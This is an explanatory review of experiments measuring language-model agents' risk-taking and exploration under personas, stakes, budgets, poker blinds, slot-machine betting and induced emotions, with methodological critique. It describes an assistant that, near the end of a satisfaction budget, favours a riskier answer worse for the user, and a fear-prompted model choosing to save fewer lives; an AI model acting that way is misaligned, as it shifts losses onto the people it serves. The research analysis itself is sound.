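Agents given the cautious persona seem to have followed it as an instruction to avoid all risk, rather than become more cautious in disposition. The persona only told them to "lean toward" safety, yet all 50 chose location 1 in every round, as did the agents given a more strongly worded version. Their fitted curvature was 0, the lowest value the fit allowed, and their fitted learning rate was also 0 because they never went anywhere they could learn about the predators. An extremely cautious agent would behave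 the same way, so the task can't rule out a real change in disposition. One test would be to make location 2 offer a hundred times as much reward for almost no extra danger. A merely cautious agent should then move, while one following the instruction literally would stay.

The bold persona produced something more like a changed attitude to risk. Its wording mirrors the cautious persona's, so an agent that took it literally would always choose location 9. Instead, these agents chose location 7 on average and stayed further back from the more dangerous predator, so they were still weighing danger against reward, but with a different balance. They earned about 14.7 points a round, compared with 11.6 for agents without a persona.

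The persona that asks for the highest average payoff made agents more risk-averse, which simple obedience doesn't explain. An agent that followed the instruction would have a curvature of 1, but these agents had a curvature of 0.33, about half that of agents with no persona. Okada and colleagues later used this text as their "averse" persona because of the behaviour it produced, although it tells the agent not to "lean bold or cautious". A tester who judged personas by their wording would have put it near the middle of the range from bold to cautious.

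The personas changed more than risk attitude. The fitted learning rate fell from 0.89 with the neutral persona to 0.45 with the bold one, and how much agents applied a result at one location to its neighbours also fell by about half. Okada and colleagues held β at 5 for every agent, so any change in noise would have had to show up in these parameters or in the curvature.

The agents then played in pairs, with each pair's location set at the midpoint of the two agents' choices, and they moved towards their partners. The persona text hadn't changed, so it hadn't fixed a single way of playing. But unlike people, the agents hardly responded to their partners' latest moves.

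The behavior of sellers in an auction experiment looks more like instruction-following. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet set a minimum price in each of 60 auctions. A higher minimum can bring in more money but risks losing the sale. Each model played 40 agents, each with the age, gender, race and field of study of a real participant.

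Even with these profiles, the agents' prices varied less than people's. People's prices were as varied as an even choice among about 34 prices, compared with about eight for the Claude models and three for GPT-4o. Describing who the agent was apparently did little. Instructions about risk had a clear and predictable effect on the agents' behaviour, but it still lacked the diversity that people showed. Feng and colleagues fitted no risk parameters, so it is unknown how far their instructions moved a.

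Neither experiment removed the persona after introducing it. In the predator task, every call to the model began with the persona, so the results show only how agents behave while the persona is in the prompt. A tester could remove it halfway through a run, keep the history, and compare the agent's next choices with those of an agent that saw the same history but never had a persona. Another control would be to attribute the same sentence to someone else, for example "the previous operator thought risk-taking was worthwhile". If the agent still became bolder, it would be responding to more than an instruction about its own behaviour.

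The distinction matters less for an agent whose system prompt always contains a persona, because the company deploys the persona with the agent. The tester should then measure the agent with that exact text in place, since giving an agent an even-handed persona can evidently make it more cautious than giving it none.

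## How stakes and budgets change risk-taking

Raising the stakes by multiplying every payoff by ten can greatly change a fitted parameter, even if the agent makes exactly the same choices as before.

### Why ten times the payoff can give a tenth of the β

The inverse temperature β depends on the units of the payoffs. An agent with a β of 0.3, as in the earlier example, picks an arm that leads by 2 points 65% of the time. If the tester multiplies every payoff by ten, the lead becomes 20 points. If the agent still picks that arm 65% of the time, the product of β and the lead is still 0.6, so the fitted β is 0.03. A tester who compared 0.3 with 0.03 would wrongly conclude that high stakes had made the agent much noisier.

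When every payoff is multiplied by ten, perseveration ρ also rises tenfold because it is measured in points. The uncertainty bonus φ stays the same only if the tester multiplies the Kalman filter's starting and noise variances by 100. With the old variances, the uncertainty S would be ten times too small and φ would be ten times too large. The curvature a stays the same because multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change how two values of x^a compare.

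The remedy is to divide each reward by the multiplier before fitting, so that both conditions use the same units. The fit will still detect real changes. For example, if the agent responded to the full 20-point lead and picked that arm 99.8% of the time, β would rise from 0.3 to 3 after the division, showing that the agent had become stricter. Division doesn't correct for adding a constant to the rewards or changing their sign, because those changes also affect how the rewards compare with what the agent expects from an untried arm.

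### Four things that "stakes" can mean

A tester who raises "the stakes" may be changing any of four things, and a sensible agent should respond differently to each.

| What changes | Example for the deployment agent | Reasonable response from a risk-neutral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff size | Every score counts ten times as much | Choose as before |
| Remaining budget | The service can afford 5 more minutes of downtime instead of 50 | Depends on how many deployments are left |
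| Cost of ruin | Running out of downtime ends the project, or ends it and brings a fine | Take fewer risks as the fine grows |
| Described consequences | The scores are the same, but the service belongs to a hospital | Depends on whether the scores already include the harm |

Published experiments often change two of these factors at once. It is also unclear whether any of them matters to an agent that never receives the money.

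### Real and imaginary money

People respond to large stakes mainly when the money is real. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people a menu of ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person would pick the safer lottery four times, then switch to the riskier one. Holt and Laury also offered the same menu with every prize 20, 50 or 90 times as large, sometimes for cash and sometimes hypothetically.

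In this first experiment, people made the large paid choices after the small paid ones and usually after the hypothetical ones too. The economist Glenn Harrison and others objected that this order could have exaggerated the effect. In 2005, Holt and Laury published new data from people who each saw only one version of the menu.

| Average number of safe choices | Original prizes | 20 times | 50 times | 90 times |
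|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, first experiment | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Hypothetical, first experiment | n/a | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Paid, separate groups | 5.7 | 6.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Hypothetical, separate groups | 5.6 | 5.7 | n/a | n/a |

One more safe choice indicates substantially more risk aversion. Someone who makes six safe choices has a curvature a between 0.32 and 0.59, while someone who makes seven has one between 0.03 and 0.32. With the original prizes, people chose almost the same way whether the money was real or hypothetical. Order effects apply to agents too, so it is best to run each level of stakes in a fresh conversation.

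### What a stake is for a model that receives nothing

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a study from Rethink Priorities, found that newer language models become more cautious as the sums at stake grow, even though the money is hypothetical. People's choices barely change when imaginary sums grow. Each model chose between a sure sum and a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times an average amount, which ranged from $10 to $10 million.

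Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average payout to get a certain amount instead when that average was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. Over the same range, the share rose from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at all stakes.

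An agent with a constant a gives up the same percentage at every scale, so no fixed curvature can explain these increases. For this gamble, giving up 5% corresponds to an a of about 0.6. An agent that valued money logarithmically would give up 13%, and at $10 million Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are slightly more cautious than such an agent.

The researchers suggest that the models may be copying how people behave with large sums, or that safety training taught them to be more careful when more is at stake. They did not separate the models' attitude to risk from how useful the money is. For most people, the first $5 million would improve their lives far more than the next $10 million, so a model that answers as such a person would should become more careful.

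Larger sums may also reveal caution that was already there. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* tested models' advice on lotteries worth up to $10. The models often treated these as maths problems and recommended whichever option had the higher average. Prizes of at least $1,000 were needed to distinguish models that clearly differed in other tests. If a model calculates averages for small sums but gives cautious advice about large ones, its *a* would appear to change, when in fact the model would be switching between two ways of answering.

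Telling models what their winnings will decide can also change how much risk they take. In another part of *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, models gambled for tokens with no stated use. The researchers then told them that their final token count would decide how many processor cores they got, how strongly their future responses would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person received. Risk-taking shifted reliably in 20 of the 42 usable comparisons, and 18 of those shifts were towards caution.

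Opus 5 responded to the cores and the steering. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded to neither but became more cautious when a person's tokens turned into dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of these consequences. The researchers leave open whether any model treated the outcomes as real. They first measured how each model responds to bare gambles of different sizes and spreads, then looked for changes beyond that baseline, to separate the effect of a description from the effect of its numbers.

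A consequence that affects how a model chooses between gambles may not motivate it to work harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if their text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the text written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

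The models could have done better, since a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They also wrote worse texts when the sponsor would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman therefore conclude that a model's stated preference for an outcome shouldn't count as evidence that the outcome works as an incentive.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes incentives that change the payoffs from those that only state a goal. In four tasks, giving extra weight to a goal the agent already had, or restating how its performance would be measured, barely changed its behaviour.

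Both of these studies measured something other than risk-taking. Their results may differ from the token experiment's because describing a consequence changes which choice seems appropriate, and taking the sure amount is an obvious response to a serious situation. An essay has no equally obvious safe option. Payoff size therefore belongs in the rules of the task, where it affects what the agent earns, and a sentence about how much the outcome matters should be a separate condition.

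### How a limited budget changes the best choice

A budget can change an agent's behaviour without changing its attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent whose only goal is to maximise its total reward. The agent must stop when its budget reaches zero, and it can't lose more than it has.

In one example, an agent starts with $1 and plays a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so it pays nothing on average.

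1. If it picks gold first and loses, it loses only $1, because that is all it has. If it wins, it has $11.
2. With three rounds in total, an agent that wins the first round and then plays as well as possible ends with $13.75 on average. It wins half the time, so picking gold first is worth about $6.88.
3. Picking silver first gives the agent $2 with two rounds left, which is worth $6.50. Gold is therefore better.
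4. With ten rounds in total, the agent can collect $1 every time and finish with $11. Picking gold first is now worth only $10, because half the time the agent misses the nine rounds that follow. Silver is better.

If the agent started with $100, it would always pick silver, since it would have to pay any loss in full. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. With a large enough budget, the agent takes the option with the best average. With a small budget, it tends to protect its survival when many rounds remain and to gamble near the end. The agent values money linearly throughout (a = 1). A tester who fitted a curvature to single choices and ignored the budget and the remaining rounds would wrongly infer that the agent's risk attitude had shifted.

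The gambling becomes a problem when someone else bears the losses. In another example, an AI assistant chooses how to answer a user, who ends the conversation when their satisfaction runs out. A moderate answer gains 10 points of satisfaction 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise. A very detailed answer gains 10 points 95% of the time and loses 100 otherwise. The moderate answer is better for the user, with an average gain of 7 points rather than 4.5. But if only 10 points of satisfaction remain and this is the last answer, the assistant can't lose more than 10 either way. The detailed answer is then worth 9 points to the assistant on average, and the moderate one 8.

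Raising the penalty from 100 points to 1,000 would not help, because the assistant can still lose only 10 points. Similarly, a larger outage penalty may have no effect on the deployment agent once it has almost used up its downtime allowance. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding safer outcomes instead, or making the agent plan further ahead.

Five language models also played the coin game, as an illustration rather than a full experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 picked gold with three rounds and silver with ten, as the theory predicts. When prompted to answer quickly, they picked silver with three rounds too. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason before answering, always picked silver.

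The right choice doesn't prove that a model understood the game. In the ten-round version, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right coin even though it wrongly counted the full $10 loss in the last round. It had correctly limited the loss in the three-round version. The prompt also requires the player to "pay up" after a loss but never explains what happens to a debt. A model that counted the remaining $9 as a debt would be right to pick silver. A tester should state who covers losses beyond the budget, since the best choice depends on it.

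### Poker with rising blinds

Rong and colleagues varied both the size of the forced bets and the budget in their poker study. Two players must make these bets, the small blind and the big blind, before each hand of Texas Hold'em. In the main experiment, each player started with 1,000 chips and the big blind was 10, 50, 100 or 200. The same model played all six seats at a table, with thirty sessions at each level. At the smallest blinds, the baseline described earlier, the models entered between about 18% and 45% of hands.

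Rong and colleagues summarised the changes by fitting a straight line across the four levels. The table shows the slopes in percentage points per level. A slope of −4.75 means a drop of about 14 points from the smallest blinds to the largest.

| Model | Change in hands entered, per level | Change in hands raised before the flop, per level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.18 | −0.82 |
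| GPT-5.4 | −2.28 | −3.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.91 | −2.46 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.67 | −2.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.75 | −3.06 |

Rong and colleagues interpret the drops as adaptation to risk and describe Gemini as nearly insensitive to it. But playing fewer hands could reflect skill rather than caution, because good poker strategy also depends on how many big blinds a player has left, and that number fell from 100 to 5. The prompt also included instructions to account for "pot odds" and "effective stack".

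A skilled player might not enter fewer hands. Some hands are worth playing only because they occasionally win a very large pot, and these lose value when stacks are short relative to the blinds. But larger blinds can also favour playing more hands. Suppose an opponent bets all 1,000 chips, everyone else folds, and the player in the big blind must decide whether to call. With blinds of 5 and 10, the player must add 990 chips to win 1,015, and needs about a 49% chance of winning to break even. With blinds of 100 and 200, the player must add 800 to win 1,300, and needs only about 38%.

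Larger blinds also use up a waiting player's chips faster. A player who folded every hand would last about 400 hands with the smallest blinds but only about 20 with the largest.

GPT-5.4's pattern looks the least like skill. Standard advice for stacks of ten big blinds or fewer is to go all in or fold, so a skilled player should raise in most of the hands it enters. GPT-5.4 raised in a little under half of the hands it entered with the smallest blinds and, if the slopes describe the change well, in roughly a quarter with the largest blinds. It may avoid large bets, or it may lack the skill to play a short stack.

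Rong and colleagues didn't compare the models with optimal play, but they published the complete logs. Someone could use a poker solver, a program that calculates near-optimal strategies, to find the best action in each recorded situation and check whether the models' mistakes became more cautious as the blinds rose. Multiplying both the blinds and the stacks by ten would be another useful control, because the best strategy would stay the same and any change in the models' play would be a response to the size of the numbers.

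In a second experiment, Rong and colleagues kept the blinds fixed and cut one player's stack to 500 or 100 chips. Most models entered fewer hands with a short stack, and MiMo showed the largest drop. GPT-5.4 entered about as many hands but raised less with 100 chips. Gemini again hardly changed, and no model started playing recklessly.

The short-stack results don't contradict the analysis of Jarne Ornia and colleagues. Gold is attractive in the coin game because it offers a large prize for a small loss. A poker player with 100 chips left doesn't get that offer, because they can lose all 100 and can win at most 100 from each opponent. The short-stack results also come from only ten runs per condition. With that many runs, a comparison between two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the shift is at least 1.3 standard deviations.

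### A slot machine with a choice of bets

In poker it is hard to tell which choices are too risky. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) uses a slot machine with a known best strategy. Each bet has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the player loses 10% of every bet on average. A risk-neutral agent that knows the odds should therefore stop immediately, whereas in the Cambridge Gambling Task a larger bet at good odds raises the average score.

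Each game began with $100 and ended when the agent stopped or went bankrupt. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the agent chose a bet between $5 and $100. Lee and colleagues tested each betting rule with 32 prompts, one for every combination of five optional pieces of text: an instruction to the agent to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint about a hidden pattern, the size of a win, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games per prompt under each rule, or 1,600 games per rule.

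| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average total staked, $10 bets | Average total staked, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | $18 | $128 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | $26 | $82 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3% | 48% | $58 | $177 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 21% | $51 | $483 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72% | $90 | $570 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5% | $38 | $182 |

Much of this gap was almost inevitable, because an agent that bets $10 at a time has to lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, and with fixed bets the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average. When they could choose their bets, a single $100 loss was enough to bankrupt them. Only eight of the 32 prompts gave both the odds and the prize, so in the others an early bet could also have been a reasonable way to learn about the machine.

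To address the difference in bet size, Lee and colleagues ran a matched-cap control in which both groups had the same maximum bet of $10, $30, $50 or $70. One group had to bet the maximum every round, while the other could bet any amount up to it. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash with all five pieces of text in the prompt. The group that could choose went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 percentage points at $10 and 45 at $70. Larger permitted bets therefore can't explain the whole effect.

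Agents that could choose their bets could also bet small, which kept the game going. When GPT-4o-mini could bet up to $70, it bet only $15 to $20 on average but played for 17 to 20 rounds. So the control shows that letting agents choose their bets led to more bankruptcies, but it doesn't show that they preferred bigger gambles.

Another experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B varied how much freedom the model had to set its bet. When the bet was always $70, the model went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it chose a bet of up to $70 at the start and had to keep it, the rate was 5%. When it could choose again every round, the rate rose to 85%, and raising the maximum to $100 made no difference. The 2% figure is hard to interpret, because one $70 loss leaves only $30, too little for another $70 bet. But the rise from 5% to 85% is strong evidence that the ability to revise the bet matters. For an agent that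 spends real money, fixing the size of each purchase in advance would be an easy safeguard to test.

Lee and colleagues attribute the jump to loss chasing, or taking bigger risks to win back lost money. After a loss, the share of their balance that agents bet rose by 58% when they could choose the amount, compared with 10% when the bet was fixed. But this share rises after a loss even if the bet stays the same. An agent that bets $35 out of $100, loses and bets $35 again has gone from betting 35% of its balance to betting 54%, which is also a relative increase of 54%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the share as a measure of exposure to risk rather than proof of larger bets. A better test would compare the dollar amounts agents bet after wins and after losses at the same balance.

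An investment game gave clearer evidence about risk attitude. The agent chose between stopping and three gambles that lost money on average. The gambles with the most and the least spread had the same average loss. Prompts that told the agent to set its own goal raised the share of choices with the most spread from 26–32% to 38–42%, and the bankruptcy rate nearly doubled, from about 19% to 36%. These figures are averages across models that differed widely. Gemini-2.5-Flash took the gamble with the most spread most of the time regardless of the prompt, while Gemma-2-9B almost never took it.

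Payoff size mattered even more in this game. Among agents that had to invest the maximum, raising that maximum from $10 to $70 increased the bankruptcy rate from 6% to 47%. The increase is mostly arithmetic, because larger bets use up the agents' $100 sooner.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of choices and do not claim that the models feel craving or withdrawal. The pattern resembles some clinical signs of problem gambling. The models kept playing a losing game, risked more of their balance after losses and, in the investment game, often raised their targets as they played. Explicitly telling the models to maximise the average result reduced the gap between fixed and chosen bets in every model that showed a gap, so the behaviour responds at least partly to instructions.

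Lee and colleagues also changed how much the two open models bet by altering their internal activity. They calculated the average difference in activity between rounds where a model bet unusually boldly and rounds where it bet unusually cautiously, given its balance and the round number. Adding this difference while the model was deciding made it bet more, and removing it made it bet less. This is good evidence that the activity influences bet size, but it doesn't show that the models have anything like a craving.

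In people, a diagnosis of gambling disorder requires a persistent or recurring problem that causes distress or harm. The agent in this experiment started each game with no memory of earlier ones, so the experiment couldn't show whether gambling leads to more gambling. Researchers could test this by giving an agent with memory a long record of its own bets and comparing it with an agent that saw the same wins and losses but didn't choose the bets. If the first agent then bet more than the second in a new game with the same balance and odds, the comparison with addiction would be much stronger.

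## How emotional context changes exploration and risk-taking

People's moods affect their choices even when the odds and payoffs stay the same. Researchers have based most of their predictions about language models on experiments on people.

### Anxiety and mood in people

Anxiety covers several tendencies, which may affect exploration differently. Fan and colleagues used questionnaires to separate bodily symptoms, such as trembling, from worry, negative mood and low self-esteem. Only the bodily symptoms were linked to directed exploration as described earlier. In the first experiment, people gave relative uncertainty an average weight of 0.137 in their choices. One extra unit of bodily anxiety (normally a standard deviation) lowered this weight by 0.070, or about half, and raised the weight on the difference in value by 0.217, from about 1.58. People with more bodily anxiety were therefore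 less drawn to the uncertain machine and chose less randomly, so they explored less in both ways.

In a second experiment, participants also predicted each machine's payoff and rated their confidence. Participants with more bodily anxiety underestimated the difference in uncertainty between the machines. They may have explored less because they noticed less uncertainty, and a fitted φ can't distinguish this from a dislike of the unknown. Both experiments measured lasting traits, so they can't show how temporary anxiety affects exploration.

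*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* describes a 2008 study in which Marieke de Vries and colleagues put people in a happy or sad mood for the Iowa Gambling Task. Happy participants' gains rose sharply early in the game, while sad participants improved more gradually. The usual explanation is that happy people follow hunches and sad people deliberate.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) summarises the human evidence on gambles with stated odds as showing that fear makes people more cautious and anger makes them bolder, though the effects vary between tasks. Anger and fear are both unpleasant, agitated states, so an experiment that induces "negative emotion" in general could easily find no overall effect.

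### An early result with GPT-3.5

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) fitted exploration parameters to a language model's choices after emotional prompts. They asked GPT-3.5 to write texts of about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or, for the neutral condition, a fact it knew. They used three texts per condition, placing one before a ten-round, two-armed bandit task and running 200 games with each text.

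Coda-Forno and colleagues fitted Gershman's rule and compared the anxious texts with the happy ones. The anxious texts lowered the weight on the difference in value by 0.69, and raised the weight on relative uncertainty by 0.11 and the weight on value divided by total uncertainty by 0.99. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that anxiety increased both directed and random exploration.

The comparison with happy texts makes this hard to interpret, because the happy texts could have reduced exploration while the anxious ones did nothing. The rewards point that way. After a happy text, GPT-3.5 earned 0.45 points more per round than after a neutral one and 0.49 more than after an anxious one. The anxious and neutral conditions therefore differed by only about 0.04 points. (The paper describes this last difference as not significant but prints 0.45 and p = 0.003 beside it, probably by mistake.)

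It is also unclear whether the anxious texts made choices noisier. They lowered the first weight, but they raised the third, which makes an agent follow value more strictly at any given level of uncertainty. If the weights apply to values in raw points, the two changes cancel out when total uncertainty is about 1.4 points, roughly its level once the model has tried each arm once. The anxious texts would then have made choices noisier above that level and less noisy below it. In a game where the model had tried both arms, its choices would therefore have been less noisy for most of the game, even though the change is described as "more random exploration".

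The increase in directed exploration is easier to interpret, and bodily anxiety has the opposite effect in people. But the increase is small, and because each condition used only three texts, it may reflect the topics of those texts.

In 2024, Coda-Forno and colleagues retitled the paper *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*. The new version covers many more models, but its title and conclusions no longer mention exploration. The conclusions concern an anxiety questionnaire and a test of social bias. In four of the six models that answered the questionnaire consistently, more anxious texts led to more biased answers. The exploration result has therefore still been shown in only one old model.

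### Putting an agent in an angry scene

The July 2026 study *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* is a much larger test. A model first writes a scene that would give it a certain emotion, without naming the emotion. The experimenters insert this scene into the conversation as the model's own answer to "How are you feeling right now?" and then start the Iowa task. Presenting the scene this way makes the model less likely to say that it has no feelings.

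To check the scenes, the researchers had six models rate them for valence (how pleasant the emotion is, from −1 to 1) and arousal (how activated it is, from 0 to 1). Each model produced 40 scenes for each of four emotions. Anger scenes were on average 0.76 away from a neutral reference point and clustered tightly, with an average spread of 0.13. Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini rated some anger and sadness scenes identically, so the researchers left both out of the main experiment. Three people also sorted 80 scenes by emotion and were right 95% of the time.

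The study calls the model ratings self-ratings, but the prompt tells the model to rate the emotion in the text, "not your own emotion". The check therefore shows that models can write recognisably angry scenes, but not that writing one puts the agent in an angry state or that the scene still influences it thirty rounds later.

The main experiment tested GPT-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three setups: with the full record of past rounds, with a short written memory, or with only brief reasoning before each choice. Each of the 12 combinations of model and setup had 18 matched runs with and without the emotional scene. The score is the number of draws from good decks minus the number from bad ones. None of the four emotions tested on GPT-oss-20b with a written memory (happiness, sadness, anxiety and anger) substantially changed its long-term performance. The detailed comparisons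 across the 12 combinations cover only anger and the first 40 rounds.

### How much the null result rules out

The researchers conclude that anger has no stable average effect, because almost none of the 48 comparisons mentioned earlier were significant. But testing each comparison separately can miss a small effect present in many of them. Averaging the published differences over the three agent designs gives a different impression.

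| Model | Change in 40-round score with anger | Change in profit with anger, as a percentage of the starting loan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.9 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.4 | −12.3 |

Profit was lower with anger in 10 of the 12 cells, and the average change across all 12 was −6.4 percentage points. If the cells are independent, the published p-values give this average a standard error of about 2.6, so chance alone would rarely produce it (p ≈ 0.01). The average change in score was −2.1, just short of significance. Moving one draw from a bad deck to a good one changes the score by 2, so the agents made about one fewer good draw in forty rounds with anger.

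This is weak evidence that anger did harm, since profit is one of four outcomes in the table and the calculation comes after the fact. The study also had no matched control, so a dull scene of the same length might have lowered profit as much. Still, the results are consistent with a small loss in three of the models and little or no change in GPT-oss-20b, the largest of the four. They don't support the claim that the average effect is zero.

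The study overstates its sensitivity for part of the data. For each cell, it reports the smallest change in a 20-round score that it had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B with the full record. But in rounds 21 to 40, the observed change in this cell was −5.9 points and wasn't significant. The published figures match what the p-values imply for rounds 1 to 20. The same calculation for rounds 21 to 40 gives about 10 points in this cell, equivalent to moving five of the twenty draws. Anger could have had a large effect in those rounds without the study detecting it.

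### Anger and early exploration

The clearest positive results concern how soon agents settle on a deck, measured by how many different decks each agent tried in its first ten rounds. Among agents with the full record, anger lowered this number for Qwen3-4B (d = −0.85) and Qwen2.5-7B (d = −0.87), but raised it for GPT-oss-20b (d = 0.33) and Llama (d = 0.56). With 18 runs in each condition, a d of 0.87 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. Correcting for 12 cells raises that to about 0.16, so the drops could easily be chance.

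The researchers also recorded the round in which an agent locked in, defined as the start of its first run of three identical choices. The 11-round shift mentioned earlier came from Qwen2.5-7B with the full record (d = −1.29) and is the only result that remains significant after correction. With the same design, anger delayed lock-in for GPT-oss-20b, but this result is less certain (d = 0.85).

Locking in is a loose measure of commitment, because an agent choosing among four decks at random would begin its first run of three in round 19 on average. An earlier lock-in could come from a lower φ, a higher β or a higher ρ, which can lead to different behavior. An angry agent that repeats itself out of habit will ignore a large penalty, while one that follows its estimates more strictly should leave the deck once the penalty has lowered its estimate of that deck.

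The study also concludes that anger makes agents less sensitive to penalties. This is based on comparing scores from the first and second blocks of 20 rounds among agents with a written memory. GPT-oss-20b recovered from a bad first block better without the angry scene than with it. The pattern was weak in Qwen3-4B and significant only in GPT-oss-20b. The score records which decks the agent chose, so it doesn't measure how the agent reacted to losing money. Counting how often agents leave a deck immediately after a penalty would test the claim directly.

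An appendix goes further and fits a choice model, though only for GPT-oss-20b with a written memory:

P(deck) ∝ exp(βμ + γσ)

Here μ is the deck's average result so far, and σ is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has drawn from the deck. β does not multiply the uncertainty term, so γ corresponds to βφ in the model of Zhang and colleagues. With anger, β was lower in rounds 21 to 30 and γ was higher between rounds 20 and 40. Both changes would raise φ, which equals γ/β. In this cell, an angry scene seems to have made the agent follow its estimates less and seek rarely tried decks more, whereas the study's main result is that anger can reduce exploration.

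This is the closest the study comes to estimating a shift in an exploration parameter, but the estimate is weak. The researchers fitted the model to explain a pattern they had already seen in this agent, and each ten-round estimate uses at most 180 choices per condition. The model also has no ρ. An agent that stopped repeating a favourite deck would switch to less familiar ones, which could produce a higher fitted γ.

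### Fear in the prompt and fear in the activations

Tak and colleagues fitted risk parameters and compared two ways of inducing emotion. One was a prompt that told the model to pretend to feel an emotion and set the intensity with words such as "highly". The other was activation steering, which changes the numbers the model computes as it processes text, without changing the prompt.

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise an emotion from these numbers as the model read texts with emotion labels. The probe yields a direction v for that emotion. During the experiment, they added a fixed amount of it at chosen layers:

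new h = h + c × v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and c sets the strength. For Qwen3-4B, the main model, the best settings were layers 25 and 26 with c between 20 and 40.

The model then chose between sure amounts and gambles. With thinking on and no emotion, it took the option with the better average payoff almost every time, and its curvature a was close to 1. The table compares its choices under emotion with the human findings that Tak and colleagues used as a benchmark.

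| Emotion and task | People | Emotion in the prompt | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, gambles that can only win | Gamble less | Almost never gambles | Gambles less, but still responds to the average payoff |
| Anger, gambles that can only win | Gamble more | Gambles more, even when the average is worse | A smaller shift in the same direction |
| Fear, even odds of winning or losing | Weigh losses more heavily | Rejects every gamble | Weighs losses more heavily |
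| Sadness, known or unknown odds | Mind unknown odds less | Avoids unknown odds slightly more | Avoids unknown odds less |

The researchers consider the prompt's effects exaggerated and those of steering more human-like. For the first row, this partly reflects the choice of gambles. The gambles had average payoffs from 15% below to 15% above the sure amount, and winning probabilities from 30% to 70%. Any strict chooser with an a of 0.71 or less and no distortion of probabilities would reject all of them. That includes someone who made six safe choices on Holt and Laury's menu, which is ordinary caution for a person playing for large cash prizes. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that rejects every gamble is mildly or extremely risk-averse.

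Fear in the prompt also made loss aversion λ impossible to estimate, because the model rejected every gamble. Gains and losses both ranged from $5 to $14, so these rejections show only that λ was above 2.8, assuming values are otherwise linear. Gambles offering a $50 gain against a $5 loss would have tested whether the model would accept when the gain was much larger than the loss.

The models' written reasoning gives a better reason to doubt that the prompts produced a human-like change in risk attitude. In one example, Qwen3-4B had to choose between saving one life for certain and an option that saved five lives with a probability of 25% and three otherwise. The second option always saves more lives, so no degree of risk aversion justifies choosing the first. With fear in the prompt, the model worked out that the second option was better, noted that the user had asked it to pretend to be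 afraid, and chose to save one life. It seems to have followed a rule that frightened people prefer certainty, much as Okada and colleagues' cautious agents took their persona literally. In another example, a model with anger in its prompt answered that it was indifferent between $20 and $30 because an angry person wouldn't care.

Steering can also make a model's choices misleading. Under strong fear steering, a model choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow wrote that it was shaking, repeated the instructions and began to compare which option was *worse* before finally taking the $100. A tester who saw only the answer might attribute it to impatience or caution, but the model's reasoning had strayed from the question.

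### How effects grow with strength

If fear changes a risk parameter, stronger fear steering should generally change it more, and over a limited range it did. As Tak and colleagues increased the steering strength c for fear, the fitted curvature of Qwen3-4B fell smoothly from about 0.95 to 0.8. With that drop, the sure amount an agent considers equal to an even chance of $100 falls from $48 to $42. Loss aversion rose from about 1 to 1.5, so the gain the model needed before it would risk $10 rose from $10 to $15.

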